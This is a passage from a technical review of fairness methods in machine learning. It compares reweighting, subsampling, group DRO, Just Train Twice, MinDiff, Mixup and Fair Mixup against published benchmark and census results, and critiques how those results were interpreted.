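Ma and colleagues respond to these limits with an algorithm that sets how much to add to each cell. It starts with no synthetic data, tries small changes to one cell at a time, and keeps the change that most reduces the equal opportunity gap in cross-validation, as long as accuracy does not fall by more than a set amount. They tested it on simulated data with 2,000 positives and 3,000 negatives in group A, and 1,000 positives and 3,000 negatives in group B. The gap was 28.0 points without balancing, 23.6 with full balance by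 reweighting, and 21.4 with full balance by SMOTE. With the amounts set by the algorithm, the gap was 16.7 points for reweighting and 14.5 for SMOTE.

In a related simulation, Ma and colleagues made positives in group B progressively rarer. Without balancing, the gap grew at first, then shrank because the classifier was failing to recognize positives in both groups. This would look like an improvement to a reader who saw only the gap.

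Although SMOTE appears throughout these experiments, none of them tests generic oversampling. The name refers only to the interpolation rule, which the researchers applied separately within each cell, so every balanced model used group labels. Panagiotou and colleagues also used group labels throughout. Even the strategy they call "class" balances the labels inside each group, as FOS does. Both studies compare ways of generating examples and of dividing them among cells. To test whether the group labels were necessary, they would have needed a condition that applied the same generator to each whole class, regardless of group.

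Lowering the decision threshold can replace class balancing, and using a separate threshold for each group can replace much of cell balancing. *Beyond Synthetic Augmentation* (2025) reports that group-specific thresholds gave higher balanced accuracy than SMOTE and a neural-network generator on two financial datasets, both overall and in the worst group. Applying these thresholds requires knowing each applicant's sensitive attribute.

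## Reweighting and subsampling in deep networks

Reweighing narrowed the gaps on Adult because logistic regression cannot fit every person in the dataset. It has to trade errors in one cell against errors in another, and the weights determine how. A large neural network that fits its entire training set has no training errors to trade, so weights may have no effect, just as group DRO without a strong penalty did not help on the celebrity photographs. This concern applies equally to class balancing, which ignores groups, and to fairness-aware methods that give some cells more weight.

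### Fixed weights and changing weights

If $L_c(f)$ is the average training loss in cell $c$, the objective of group DRO is

$$\min_f \; \max_c \; L_c(f)$$

Training on only the worst cell at each step can be unstable, so Sagawa and colleagues give every cell a weight $q_c$ and change the weights gradually. At each step they multiply $q_c$ by $e^{\eta L_c}$, where $\eta$ is a small constant, and rescale the weights to add up to one. With $\eta = 0.1$, if one cell's loss stays 1.5 above another's, the ratio of its weight to the other's grows by about 16% per update. Cell reweighting instead gives all cells equal weight throughout training.

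Just Train Twice gives extra weight to the set $E$ of training examples that a first network gets wrong after a few epochs (passes through the data) of ERM. Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, train the second network to minimize

$$\lambda \sum_{i \in E} \ell\big(f(x_i), y_i\big) + \sum_{i \notin E} \ell\big(f(x_i), y_i\big)$$

where $\lambda$ is greater than 1. A briefly trained network tends to rely on whichever attribute usually predicts the label, so its mistakes should come mostly from cells where that attribute misleads. On the celebrity photographs, known as CelebA, $E$ contained 94.7% of the blond men. They made up 9.4% of $E$ but only 0.9% of the training data.

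Blond women were also overrepresented in $E$, by a factor of 5.4, even though ERM classified them fairly well. Liu and colleagues think this happened because the blond label is rare, in which case Just Train Twice is partly a form of class balancing. An experiment on bird photographs supports this explanation. Removing from $E$ a cell that had the rarer label but was already classified well lowered accuracy in the worst cell from 86.7% to 80.7%. Replacing each example in $E$ with a random one from the same cell lowered that accuracy by only 0.7 points, so the mix of cells mattered more than the choice of individual examples.

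### Results on four benchmarks

Idrissi and colleagues compared these methods with their four ways of balancing data. They used CelebA and three other datasets:

- CivilComments contains online comments labelled toxic or non-toxic. The attribute is whether a comment mentions a demographic identity, such as a religion.
- Waterbirds contains photographs of land birds and water birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds. The background is the attribute.
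- MultiNLI contains pairs of sentences. The task is to decide whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither, and the attribute is whether the second contains a negation word such as "never".

Waterbirds and MultiNLI have no sensitive attribute, but they pose the same technical problem.

For each method and dataset, the researchers drew 50 random combinations of settings and ran each combination five times. They chose the settings and stopping epoch by accuracy in the worst cell of the validation data. The table gives the resulting worst-cell test accuracy in percent.

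| Method | Group labels in training | CelebA | Waterbirds | MultiNLI | CivilComments | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | No | 79.7 | 85.5 | 67.6 | 61.3 | 73.5 |
| Just Train Twice | No | 75.6 | 85.6 | 67.5 | 67.8 | 74.1 |
| Class reweighting | No | 82.9 | 86.1 | 68.0 | 67.5 | 76.2 |
| Class subsampling | No | 79.9 | 82.4 | 64.9 | 51.2 | 69.6 |
| Cell reweighting | Yes | 84.3 | 87.6 | 69.6 | 72.0 | 78.4 |
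| Cell subsampling | Yes | 85.6 | 89.1 | 68.9 | 71.8 | 78.8 |
| Group DRO | Yes | 86.9 | 87.1 | 78.0 | 69.9 | 80.5 |

Group DRO has the best average only because of MultiNLI. On the other three datasets it averages 81.3%, the same as cell reweighting and slightly less than cell subsampling (82.2%). ERM averages 75.5% on those three, so group DRO gains 5.8 points over it. Class reweighting, the fairness-unaware method, averages 78.8%, a gain of 3.3 points.

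MultiNLI also gives a rough idea of the noise. Its three classes are almost equal in size, so class subsampling discards only 309 of 206,175 examples and is nearly identical to ERM, yet it scored 2.7 points lower. Differences of two or three points elsewhere in the table, including the 2.1 points between class reweighting and Just Train Twice, are therefore weak evidence that one method is better. They do suggest that Just Train Twice has no large advantage over class reweighting, which has two fewer settings to tune and took about half as long per epoch.

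In earlier experiments by Liu and colleagues on the same four datasets, Just Train Twice beat ERM by 16.2 points on average, compared with 0.6 here. Most of the difference comes from ERM, whose average rose from 61.3% to 73.5%, and from 47.2% to 79.7% on CelebA, while the average for Just Train Twice fell from 77.4% to 74.1%. Both teams selected models by worst-cell accuracy, so ERM's improvement plausibly came from a broader search over its settings. The two teams' figures for CivilComments are not strictly comparable, because Liu and colleagues used 16 overlapping cells. They acknowledged that simple label balancing performed about as well as group DRO on this dataset.

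Class subsampling did worst, and Idrissi and colleagues advise against it. LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024), in *The Group Robustness is in the Details*, found that its effect depends on which class contains the small cells. In CelebA, the only small cell, blond men, is in the rarer class, so subsampling keeps all of them and raises their share of the data from 0.9% to 2.9%. In Waterbirds, the more common class contains a small cell of 184 land birds on water, and subsampling leaves about 56 of them. This is consistent with the lower Waterbirds score in the table, but it doesn't explain the 10-point loss on CivilComments, where each of the two non-toxic cells has more than 90,000 comments.

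### Why group DRO did better on MultiNLI

Group DRO reached 78.0% on MultiNLI, 8.4 points above the next best method. Idrissi and colleagues suggest that this is because the misleading attribute is rare. Of the pairs whose second sentence contains a negation word, 76% are contradictions, but only 7% of all pairs have such a word, so the network must learn other features to classify the rest. Cell subsampling removes the correlation completely by making all six cells equal in size, but it keeps only 9,126 of the 206,175 pairs. Group DRO adjusts its weights to the losses, so it can correct a mild problem less drastically.

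They argue that cell reweighting has a similar drawback when training stops early, because the network has then seen the rare examples many times but only some of the common ones. The results only partly support this. The best run stopped after two epochs. If an epoch draws as many pairs as the dataset contains, the network had by then seen each pair in the smallest cell about 45 times and roughly 64% of the pairs in the largest cell. Reweighting lost far less data than subsampling but scored about the same, so heavy repetition of the rare pairs is probably part of the explanation.

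Sagawa and colleagues had found the same pattern: 77.7% for group DRO, 66.4% for ERM and 64.8% for cell reweighting. They believe that reweighting put too much emphasis on the rare cell and too little on the others. They also proved that when the loss is convex, as in logistic regression, some set of fixed weights reproduces the group DRO solution. In a neural network, where the loss is not convex, such weights may not exist.

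### Why weights can stop mattering

The standard explanation uses a linear classifier that predicts a label $y \in \{+1, -1\}$ from the sign of $\theta \cdot x$. The logistic loss of an example is $\log(1 + e^{-y\,\theta \cdot x})$. If the training data are separable, some $\theta$ classifies every example correctly. Making such a $\theta$ longer without changing its direction lowers the loss of every example, so the loss has no minimum, and the length $r$ of $\theta$ keeps growing as training continues.

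Only the direction $u = \theta / r$ affects the predictions. Let $m_i = y_i\, u \cdot x_i$ be the margin of example $i$, its distance from the decision boundary on the correct side, and let $w_i$ be its weight. When $r$ is large, the total loss is approximately

$$\sum_i w_i\, e^{-r m_i} = \sum_i \exp\!\Big(-r\Big(m_i - \frac{\log w_i}{r}\Big)\Big)$$

Compared with a weight of 1, a weight of 100 has the same effect as moving the example $4.6/r$ closer to the boundary. That is 0.46 when $r$ is 10 and 0.0046 when $r$ is 1,000. As $r$ grows, the examples nearest the boundary dominate the sum. The best direction is then the one that keeps the boundary as far as possible from the nearest examples:

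$$u^* = \arg\max_{\|u\|=1} \; \min_i \; y_i\, u \cdot x_i$$

This is the maximum-margin classifier. Its definition doesn't include the weights, so any set of positive weights leads to the same classifier in the end. Subsampling can still change it, because it may delete the examples nearest the boundary.

*Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2022) extended the argument to weights that change during training. Its "generalized reweighting" covers any method that repeatedly minimizes a weighted average of the training losses, including ERM, cell reweighting and group DRO. The paper proved that, for linear classifiers on separable data, any such method whose weights converge to positive values approaches the maximum-margin classifier.

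They proved a similar result for linear regression with more parameters than examples, trained to minimize squared error. Each update adds a linear combination of the examples' feature vectors to the parameters. If none of these vectors is a linear combination of the others, only one set of parameters reachable in this way fits all the examples exactly. Weighting the examples differently changes the path training takes, but it still ends at those parameters. Zhai and colleagues showed that the same holds approximately for very wide neural networks.

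Early stopping prevents this outcome by ending training while $r$ is still small. An $\ell_2$ penalty, which adds the squared size of the parameters to the loss, stops $r$ from growing without limit. *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (2021) reports that dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, does not limit $r$. The penalty has to be strong enough to make the network fit its training data noticeably worse. For wide networks in regression, Zhai and colleagues proved that if the final training loss stays below $\varepsilon$, the regularized network's predictions differ from those of ordinary ERM by at most an amount proportional to $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$.

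Another solution is to change the loss. Zhai and colleagues point to one that falls as a power of the margin, $1/(r m_i)^\alpha$, instead of exponentially. Weighting an example by $w_i$ then has the same effect as dividing its margin by $w_i^{1/\alpha}$, however large $r$ becomes, so the weight continues to influence the final classifier.

### What happens in real networks

Byrd and Lipton observed the fading effect before there was a theory for networks. In *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* (2018), they weighted classes by ratios of up to 256 to 1. The weights changed the predictions early in training, but after enough epochs most weighted networks were indistinguishable from unweighted ones. An $\ell_2$ penalty partly restored the weights' influence, but dropout did not. A student-style replication, *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning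 on Dataset Shift* (2025), reproduced both results but found that the penalty helped only when the training classes were balanced.

Early stopping interacts with group DRO much as the strong penalty did on the celebrity photographs. When Sagawa and colleagues tried it on Waterbirds, group DRO's worst-cell accuracy rose from 76.9% to 86.0%, but ERM's fell from 60.0% to 6.7%. A network that cannot fit everything fits the rare cells poorly unless training gives them extra weight, so early stopping helped only in combination with the fairness-aware objective. The fully trained networks also depart from the theory, because group DRO was 17 points ahead of ERM even though both had fitted the training data perfectly.

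Idrissi and colleagues measured how much each method lost when they allowed only weak regularization and no early stopping. Cell subsampling lost 1.5 points on average, cell reweighting 12 and group DRO 10.3. That left cell subsampling at 77.3%, cell reweighting at 66.4% and ERM at 64.1%. The maximum-margin argument predicts the small loss for subsampling. Group DRO was still at 70.2%, perhaps because models trained for only seven epochs on the two text datasets, too few to approach the limit.

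Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, explain the early benefit of reweighting by the order in which a network learns. They trained a network on four handwritten digits, two with 100 examples each and two with 10. Under ERM, it could tell the common digits apart by step 40, common from rare digits by step 150, and the rare digits from each other only by step 183. With reweighting, it learned all three distinctions by about step 70. In their simplified mathematical model, a network takes about $\sqrt{R}$ times as long to distinguish rare classes as common ones, where $R$ is the ratio of their sizes. Reweighting removes this delay, but training still ends at the same point as under ERM. They analyzed classes and did not test cells within a class.

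Real training may stop long before the maximum-margin limit. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (*On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, 2025) retrained only the final layer of a network. That layer is a linear classifier, so the theory should apply well to it, but it had still not converged to the maximum-margin solution after ten times the usual number of steps. LaBonte and colleagues offer a simpler explanation, that reweighting fails in long runs because the network sees the few examples in the rarest cell so often that it memorizes them.

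Both explanations suggest using regularization, and newer work on language models supports this. *STaR-DRO* (2026) applies a method that gives more weight to persistently difficult groups to Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a model with about three billion parameters. The method worked best with a sufficiently strong $\ell_2$ penalty, which also reduced the differences in loss between groups.

### The same problem with a fairness penalty

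Fairness penalties can lose their effect for a related reason. MinDiff, part of Google's TensorFlow software, adds a penalty to the ordinary loss based on how differently the network scores people with positive labels in two groups. If the network fits its training data perfectly, it gives all of these people a score close to 1, so the penalty is close to zero however large the gap between the groups is on new data.

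Veldanda, Brugere and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness via In-Processing in the Over-parameterized Regime*, varied the width of a network trained on CelebA. In a narrow network that could not fit all the photographs, MinDiff reduced the gap in true positive rates between blond men and women from 48.8 to 37.1 points. In the widest network the gap went from 42.5 to 41.6 points, a change well within the uncertainty. Veldanda and colleagues expect any penalty based on errors to lose its effect in wide networks, but not one based on demographic parity. A network that reproduces every training label also reproduces the difference in positive rates between the groups, so a demographic parity penalty stays above zero.

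Regularization helped here too. The researchers set group-specific thresholds to keep the gap below 10 points, then compared test error. For the widest network, it was 5.76% without MinDiff, 6.07% with MinDiff, and 4.70% with MinDiff and early stopping. MinDiff with flooding, which reverses the direction of training whenever the ordinary loss falls below a set level, gave 4.67%. But this comparison did not include early stopping or flooding without MinDiff, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement depends on MinDiff.

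### Group labels in model selection

Idrissi and colleagues selected models by worst-cell accuracy, so even ERM and class reweighting benefited from group labels. On CelebA, they chose from up to 3,000 candidates (50 combinations of settings times 60 epochs). They also report how much each method lost when they selected by average validation accuracy, which requires no group labels. The last column below shows the results after subtracting those losses.

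| Method | Selected by worst-cell accuracy | Loss | Selected by average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 73.5 | 15.6 | 57.9 |
| Just Train Twice | 74.1 | 19.7 | 54.4 |
| Class reweighting | 76.2 | 13.1 | 63.1 |
| Class subsampling | 69.6 | 24.4 | 45.2 |
| Cell reweighting | 78.4 | 17.2 | 61.2 |
| Cell subsampling | 78.8 | 10.4 | 68.4 |
| Group DRO | 80.5 | 14.9 | 65.6 |

The losses range from 10 to 24 points, more than the difference between ERM and group DRO under either rule. Compared with ERM without group labels, using labels only for selection adds 15.6 points, and using them only for training, through group DRO, adds 7.7. Using them for both adds 22.6, close to the sum of the separate gains. With cell subsampling in place of group DRO, using labels only for training adds 10.5 points and using them for both adds 20.9, about 5 less than the sum, so the two uses partly substitute for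 each other.

Regularization helps explain why model selection matters so much. Liu and colleagues found that tuning for average accuracy usually led to weaker $\ell_2$ penalties and longer training, the conditions under which reweighting loses its effect. On CelebA, tuning this way reduced the worst-cell accuracy of Just Train Twice from 81.1% to 40.6%. Selection needs few labels, though. Just Train Twice still reached a worst-cell accuracy of 86.9% on Waterbirds with only 119 labelled validation images.

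Class reweighting in these experiments uses group labels for selection but not for training. A tie with group DRO would suggest only that group labels add little to training once they have guided selection, not that a developer without any group labels could do as well. The relevant class reweighting score for that developer is 63.1%, not 76.2%.

Even 63.1% may be optimistic for someone who uses standard settings. LaBonte and colleagues criticized the extensive tuning with group labels as potentially unrealistic. When they trained networks to completion with standard settings, class reweighting collapsed on CelebA and CivilComments and did no better than training without balancing. Carefully tuned early stopping appeared to prevent the collapse. Combining the two kinds of class balancing, by first discarding some of the common class and then drawing the rare class more often, also appeared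 to largely prevent it. Hill and colleagues later found that cell reweighting collapses on the same two datasets.

A developer who has validation data with group labels can also train on that data. Deep feature reweighting keeps a network trained with ERM but refits its last layer on a small held-out set with cells of equal size. Earlier work had suggested that refitting could help even if the held-out data were as unbalanced as the training data. Hill and colleagues varied the balance of both sets and found that refitting helped significantly only when the held-out cells were more equal in size than the training cells. They concluded that class-balanced refitting works mainly because it makes the cells more equal as a side effect. Explicit cell balancing still gave consistently higher worst-cell accuracy than class-balanced ERM.

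Using group labels for the whole training set can improve on this. In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026), group DRO generally corrected models better than deep feature reweighting did, but it took longer to train and its gains were smaller than the researchers had expected.

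## Mixup versus Fair Mixup, component by component

Reweighting and subsampling change how much each person in the training data counts. Mixup instead blends the data of two people, chosen without regard to group, and trains a network on the blends. Fair Mixup combines similar blending with balanced batches and a fairness penalty. Researchers can switch these components on and off to see which matter.

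### Blending two people

Zhang, Cisse and colleagues (2017), in *mixup*, proposed picking two training examples at random and blending both their features and their labels:

$$\tilde{x} = \lambda x_i + (1-\lambda)\,x_j, \qquad \tilde{y} = \lambda y_i + (1-\lambda)\,y_j$$

The mixing weight $\lambda$ is a random number between 0 and 1 drawn from a Beta$(\alpha, \alpha)$ distribution. With $\alpha = 1$, all values are equally likely. With $\alpha$ near zero, almost all values are close to 0 or 1, so the blends are nearly real examples and the method approaches ERM.

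Suppose one person is 30, works 40 hours a week and has a high income (label 1), and another is 50, works 20 hours and has a low income (label 0). With $\lambda = 0.7$, the blend is a 36-year-old who works 34 hours and has the label 0.7. The loss on this example is lowest when the network outputs 0.7. If the first person is disabled and the second is not, the blend has a disability value of 0.7 and belongs to neither group.

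Unlike SMOTE, Mixup also blends examples from different classes, which seems to matter. On small photographs, Zhang and colleagues measured an error of 4.2% for Mixup, compared with 5.5% for both ERM and a version of Mixup that blended neighbours within a class, as SMOTE does. They describe Mixup as a regularizer that makes training examples harder to memorize, because the network learns to change its output gradually between them. On six small tabular datasets, Mixup never did worse than ERM.

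### What Fair Mixup adds

A penalty on the gap between groups can be near zero on the training data and still leave a gap on new data, as happened with MinDiff on CelebA. Chuang and Mroueh (2021) tried to make such penalties generalize better with *Fair Mixup*.

They use balanced batches. On Adult, a batch contains 500 men and 500 women when the target is demographic parity, and 250 people from each cell when it is equalized odds. They then pair a person $x_0$ from one group with a person $x_1$ from the other, and blend their features. The network's average score on such blends is

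$$\mu(t) = \mathbb{E}\big[f\big(t\,x_0 + (1-t)\,x_1\big)\big]$$

As $t$ goes from 0 to 1, the blends move from one group to the other. The penalty adds up every rise and fall in the average score along this path:

$$R(f) = \int_0^1 \left|\frac{d\mu}{dt}\right| dt \;\ge\; |\mu(1) - \mu(0)|$$

The right-hand side is the demographic parity gap, computed from scores. Suppose the average score is 0.30 in one group, rises to 0.50 halfway along the path and falls to 0.32 in the other group. The gap is 0.02, but the penalty is 0.20 + 0.18 = 0.38. If the score were a linear function of the features, $\mu$ would change at a constant rate and the penalty would equal the gap. Fair Mixup can therefore differ from an ordinary gap penalty only when the model is nonlinear.

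Training minimizes the average loss on the real examples plus a multiple of $R$. The blends have no labels and are used only to compute the penalty, whereas Mixup trains on its blends. For equalized odds, Chuang and Mroueh pair people with the same label and add the penalties for the two labels.

"Fair Mixup: Fairness via Interpolation" compares Fair Mixup with ERM, an ordinary gap penalty and adversarial debiasing on Adult, CelebA and a set of online comments. For demographic parity, Fair Mixup gave the best trade-off between the gap and average precision, a measure of how well the scores rank positives above negatives. For equalized odds on Adult, it was only slightly better than the gap penalty, and the two were about equal when the scores were turned into decisions at nine thresholds. The gap penalty did better on the training data, which supports the paper's claim that Fair Mixup's advantage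 is in generalization. But the experiments did not include plain Mixup, so we can't tell how much of the improvement blending would have produced without a fairness objective.

### Calibration in every group

Halevy, Hou and Badrinath ran that comparison, but judged the methods by a different criterion, multicalibration. Calibration requires predicted probabilities to match observed frequencies. *Multicalibration* (Hebert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2018) extended this requirement to every group in a large collection, including overlapping groups such as disabled people, Black people and disabled Black people.

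In practice, researchers sort the predictions into bands, such as 60% to 70%. The violation for a collection $\mathcal{C}$ is the largest average error in any band of any group:

$$V = \max_{S \in \mathcal{C}} \; \max_{v} \; \left| \frac{1}{n_{S,v}} \sum_{i \in S_v} \big(f(x_i) - y_i\big) \right|$$

Here $S_v$ contains the $n_{S,v}$ members of group $S$ whose predictions lie in band $v$. If 100 disabled people have a predicted probability of 63% and 50 of them have the positive label, the violation in that band is 0.13. Multiaccuracy is a weaker criterion that averages the errors over the whole group. Predictions that are 10 points too high in one band and 10 points too low in another of equal size satisfy multiaccuracy but have a multicalibration violation of 0.10.

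A low violation, like a small gap, does not guarantee useful predictions. *Scaffolding Sets* (2021) points out that a predictor that ignores the features can be well calibrated overall. Multicalibration rules out only some of these predictors, such as one that gives everyone the same probability when groups have different positive rates.

### Thirteen methods on census data

Halevy, Hou and Badrinath (2025), in *Who's the (Multi-)Fairest of Them All*, trained small neural networks on two tasks from US census surveys, predicting whether a person has a job and predicting whether a person earns more than the state's median income. Each task has 40 datasets, one for each of the ten most populous states in each of four years. The employment data cover about 7.0 million people and the income data 3.5 million. The input features include race and disability, so even ERM and plain Mixup can use them,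 though neither method uses them to choose batches or penalize gaps.

The researchers measured violations over five collections of groups:

- "All" contains disabled people, every racial group with enough members to test, and the disabled members of each. This makes up to 81 groups for employment and 51 for income.
- "Large" keeps only the racial groups that make up more than 0.25% of the dataset, along with disabled people and the disabled members of those racial groups.
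- "Small" does the same for racial groups of 0.25% or less.
- "Disabled" contains disabled people alone.
- "Rarest" contains disabled people, the smallest racial group and its disabled members.

They scored each method by averaging two percentage changes relative to ERM, the increase in balanced accuracy $B$ and the decrease in the worst group's violation $V$:

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{2}\left(100\,\frac{B - B_0}{B_0} + 100\,\frac{V_0 - V}{V_0}\right)$$

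The subscript 0 marks ERM. On employment with all groups, Mixup lowered average balanced accuracy from 82.37% to 81.64%, a relative loss of 0.9%. It also lowered the average violation from 0.674 to 0.628, an improvement of 6.8%. These averages give a score of 3.0. The published score is 2.9 because Halevy and colleagues calculated the percentages separately for each dataset and then averaged them. No method lost more than about 1.25% in balanced accuracy, so the score mostly reflects the change in violation.

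Each entry in the table gives the employment score first and the income score second. "Balanced Mixup" uses balanced batches and applies an ordinary loss to blended examples. "Fair Mixup" replaces that loss with a fairness penalty.

| Method | All | Large | Small | Disabled | Rarest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced batches only | −2.7 / −3.0 | −2.4 / −4.3 | −4.3 / −11.1 | 2.1 / −12.3 | −3.8 / −6.3 |
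| Mixup | 2.9 / 1.2 | 3.1 / 1.3 | 2.6 / 3.1 | −23.2 / 3.2 | 2.0 / 1.6 |
| Balanced Mixup, by group | −3.3 / −3.1 | −3.1 / −3.5 | −4.7 / −11.5 | 4.5 / −10.8 | −5.4 / −7.3 |
| Balanced Mixup, by group and label | −2.5 / −3.4 | −2.2 / −4.1 | −4.7 / −9.7 | 4.5 / −12.1 | −4.1 / −6.2 |
| Balanced Mixup, by group and score | −2.9 / −3.1 | −2.6 / −3.0 | −5.3 / −10.3 | 3.1 / −10.8 | −5.9 / −6.6 |
| Fair Mixup, demographic parity | −3.4 / −3.3 | −2.2 / −3.4 | −5.2 / −10.8 | 3.8 / −10.1 | −5.3 / −7.7 |
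| Fair Mixup, equalized odds | −2.3 / −3.6 | −3.4 / −3.6 | −4.1 / −10.0 | 1.7 / −11.1 | −4.5 / −5.6 |
| Fair Mixup, multiaccuracy | −3.0 / −3.7 | −4.0 / −3.4 | −6.4 / −10.3 | 1.4 / −11.9 | −5.8 / −7.4 |
| Fair Mixup, multicalibration | −2.7 / −4.3 | −2.4 / −3.2 | −4.9 / −10.4 | 0.6 / −11.3 | −4.1 / −5.5 |
| Multiaccuracy post-processing | −0.5 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 0.7 | 0.5 / −1.3 | 0.4 / −2.8 | −0.3 / −1.7 |
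| Multicalibration post-processing | 8.3 / 9.9 | 12.0 / 10.0 | 7.9 / −6.6 | −15.3 / −17.8 | 8.7 / 8.3 |
| Mixup, then multicalibration post-processing | 10.4 / 11.6 | 13.0 / 14.2 | 9.2 / −2.2 | −29.3 / −11.4 | 8.7 / 13.1 |

ERM, the thirteenth method, scores zero by definition.

### Did Mixup "consistently" improve fairness?

Halevy and colleagues write that plain Mixup "consistently makes predictors fairer". Mixup improved the score by 1.2% to 3.2% in nine of ten settings, but lowered it by 23.2% in the tenth, employment with disabled people as the only group. Since balanced accuracy changed by less than 1% there, the violation must have risen by about 45%. This loss is larger than the nine gains combined, so the average change over the ten settings is −0.2%.

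The nine gains are also not independent, because ERM and plain Mixup ignore the collection of groups, so the same models serve for all five collections in a task. The same employment models gained 2.9% with all groups and lost 23.2% with disabled people alone. Disabled people are in the larger collection too, but the worst violation there comes from a different and probably much smaller group, so a deterioration for disabled people doesn't show in the score. "Consistently" may describe most of the scores, but it doesn't fit the result for disabled people, the largest disadvantaged group in the employment data.

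Small groups also make the measure noisy. The smallest group has about 30 members on average in a whole dataset, before the researchers split it into training, validation and test data, so a score band in the test data may contain only one person. If that person has a predicted probability of 10% but turns out to have a job, the violation is 0.9, even if 10% was the correct probability. The 2017 preprint of Hebert-Johnson and colleagues' *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* states its main guarantee for collections of large groups.

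*ProbabilityBench* (Dai, Tang and colleagues, 2026) measured this kind of noise in simulated tasks with known true probabilities. Even the true probabilities had a positive estimated multicalibration error at every sample size tested. Noise probably affects the measure used on the census data more because, unlike the one in *ProbabilityBench*, it does not give small cells less weight.

Noise of this kind might favour Mixup, because training on blended labels probably makes predictions less extreme. Raising that prediction from 10% to 30% would reduce the violation from 0.9 to 0.7, although the prediction would be no better calibrated. The same change would do harm in a large group that ERM already serves well. This could explain both the gains and the loss on employment, but not why Mixup also helped disabled people on the income task.

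An appendix to the extended version, *Who's the (Multi-)Fairest of Them All* (2024), lists average violations that only partly match the published scores. For the methods without post-processing, they roughly reproduce the scores in four settings: employment with all groups, and income with the small, disabled and rarest collections. In the other six, the violations under Mixup and ERM differ by at most 0.001. For disabled people on the employment task, both are 0.121, which is hard to reconcile with the published rise of 45%. An average of percentages can differ from the percentage change in an average, but differences in so many entries suggest that one of the tables contains errors. In the four matching settings, Mixup gained 1.6% to 3.2% and balanced batches lost 2.7% to 12.3%. These results are the safest evidence for ranking Mixup above group balancing, though the calculations below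 use the published scores for all ten settings.

### What each component contributed

Balanced batches without blending lowered the score in nine of ten settings. Halevy and colleagues suggest that a shortage of minority examples also limits what the network learns about the majority. Their procedure cuts the larger half of each batch to the size of the smaller half. If a group has only 30 people, each batch contains at most 60 people instead of the usual 500, and the network trains on 1,000 such batches. Repeating a few people this often can make the network memorize them, as happened in the experiments with cell reweighting.

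Balanced training also runs as many steps for each group as ERM runs in total, so with 81 groups it runs 81 times as many. The two run the same number of steps only when disabled people are the sole group. In that setting, balancing lowered the score on income by 12.3%, which extra training can't explain. It raised the score on employment by 2.1%, so balancing is not always harmful.

From plain Mixup's gains, Halevy and colleagues conclude that blending contributes more to fairness than balancing does. Yet blending made little difference once the batches were balanced. Compared with balanced batches alone, balanced Mixup by group scored between 1.6 percentage points lower and 2.4 points higher, and it was lower in seven of ten settings. On employment with all groups, the four combinations are:

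| | No blending | Blending |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary batches | 0 | 2.9 |
| Balanced batches | −2.7 | −3.3 |

If the effects added up, using both components would give 0.2, but the actual score is 3.5 points lower. Balancing may cancel the benefit of blending, or the gap may come from differences between the two kinds of blending. Plain Mixup pairs people at random and trains only on the blends. Balanced Mixup pairs people across groups, keeps the original examples and gives the loss on the blends a weight of 0.25 or 0.5. The experiment has no version of plain Mixup that keeps the original examples, so it can't separate these explanations.

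The effect of the fairness penalty was inconclusive. Three versions of Fair Mixup each have a counterpart that forms its batches in almost the same way but uses an ordinary loss on the blends. Comparing each pair in ten settings gives 30 comparisons. The penalty raised the score in 13 of them and lowered it in 17, with differences between −3.1 and 1.8 points.

All four versions of Fair Mixup improved on ERM for disabled people on the employment task, the setting closest to the one Chuang and Mroueh designed it for. But balanced batches alone gained 2.1%, and balanced Mixup by group gained 4.5%, more than any version with a penalty. So even Fair Mixup's one success is weak evidence that its fairness objective helps.

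Multicalibration post-processing had larger effects than any of these components. Halevy and colleagues set aside 25% of the training data for this step. The algorithm picks a group, finds the score band with the largest violation and shifts the scores in that band by the average error. It repeats this until no violation exceeds 0.01. It then applies the same shifts to new people, which requires knowing their race and disability status. According to *Loss Minimization Yields Multicalibration for Large Neural Networks* (2023), such a procedure can correct any predictor without raising its squared error. That guarantee may not hold for new people if the algorithm learned a shift from only a few people.

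Mixup followed by this post-processing had the best score in six settings and was almost tied for the best in a seventh. It beat post-processing alone in eight settings, so Mixup can be an alternative to a fairness-aware method and often adds something to one. But post-processing, with or without Mixup, increased violations on both tasks when disabled people were the only group. This fits the earlier paper *When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?* (2024), which, as Halevy and colleagues summarize it, found no improvement in worst-group calibration for neural networks on tabular data where each group made up at least 0.5% of the population.

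### Many groups and a different criterion

Chuang and Mroueh designed Fair Mixup's penalty for two groups. To extend it to more groups, Halevy and colleagues calculated a penalty for each group against everyone else and averaged the $k$ highest, choosing $k$ from 1, 3, 40 and 100. On employment, all four versions of Fair Mixup used $k = 100$, which averaged the penalties of every group, so one badly served group had little influence on the average. Fair Mixup's poor results with many groups may partly reflect this extension. Halevy and colleagues also tuned each method only on the California data from 2022 and applied the chosen settings to the other 39 datasets.

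Halevy and colleagues' criterion, multicalibration, conflicts with demographic parity, one of Fair Mixup's original aims. Suppose 25% of disabled people and 75% of everyone else have jobs. Calibrated predictions would average 25% and 75%, a demographic parity gap of 50 points. Closing the gap by giving both groups an average of 50% would make the predictions for each group wrong by 25 points on average. A successful demographic parity penalty can therefore increase multicalibration violations. Halevy and colleagues also tried penalties based on multiaccuracy and multicalibration, which did no better, so the conflict doesn't fully explain Fair Mixup's results. They don't report demographic parity or equalized odds gaps, so their results don't show whether Fair Mixup reduces those.

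An earlier comparison, which measured fairness by demographic parity, favoured Fair Mixup. In *Data Augmentation via Subgroup Mixup for Improving Fairness*, Navarro, Little and colleagues (2023) simulated data in which one group was a tenth the size of the other. Mixup did not improve fairness over the original data, while the Fair Mixup penalty did, with little loss of accuracy. Their version of Mixup paired only people from different classes, so it differed slightly from the original method.

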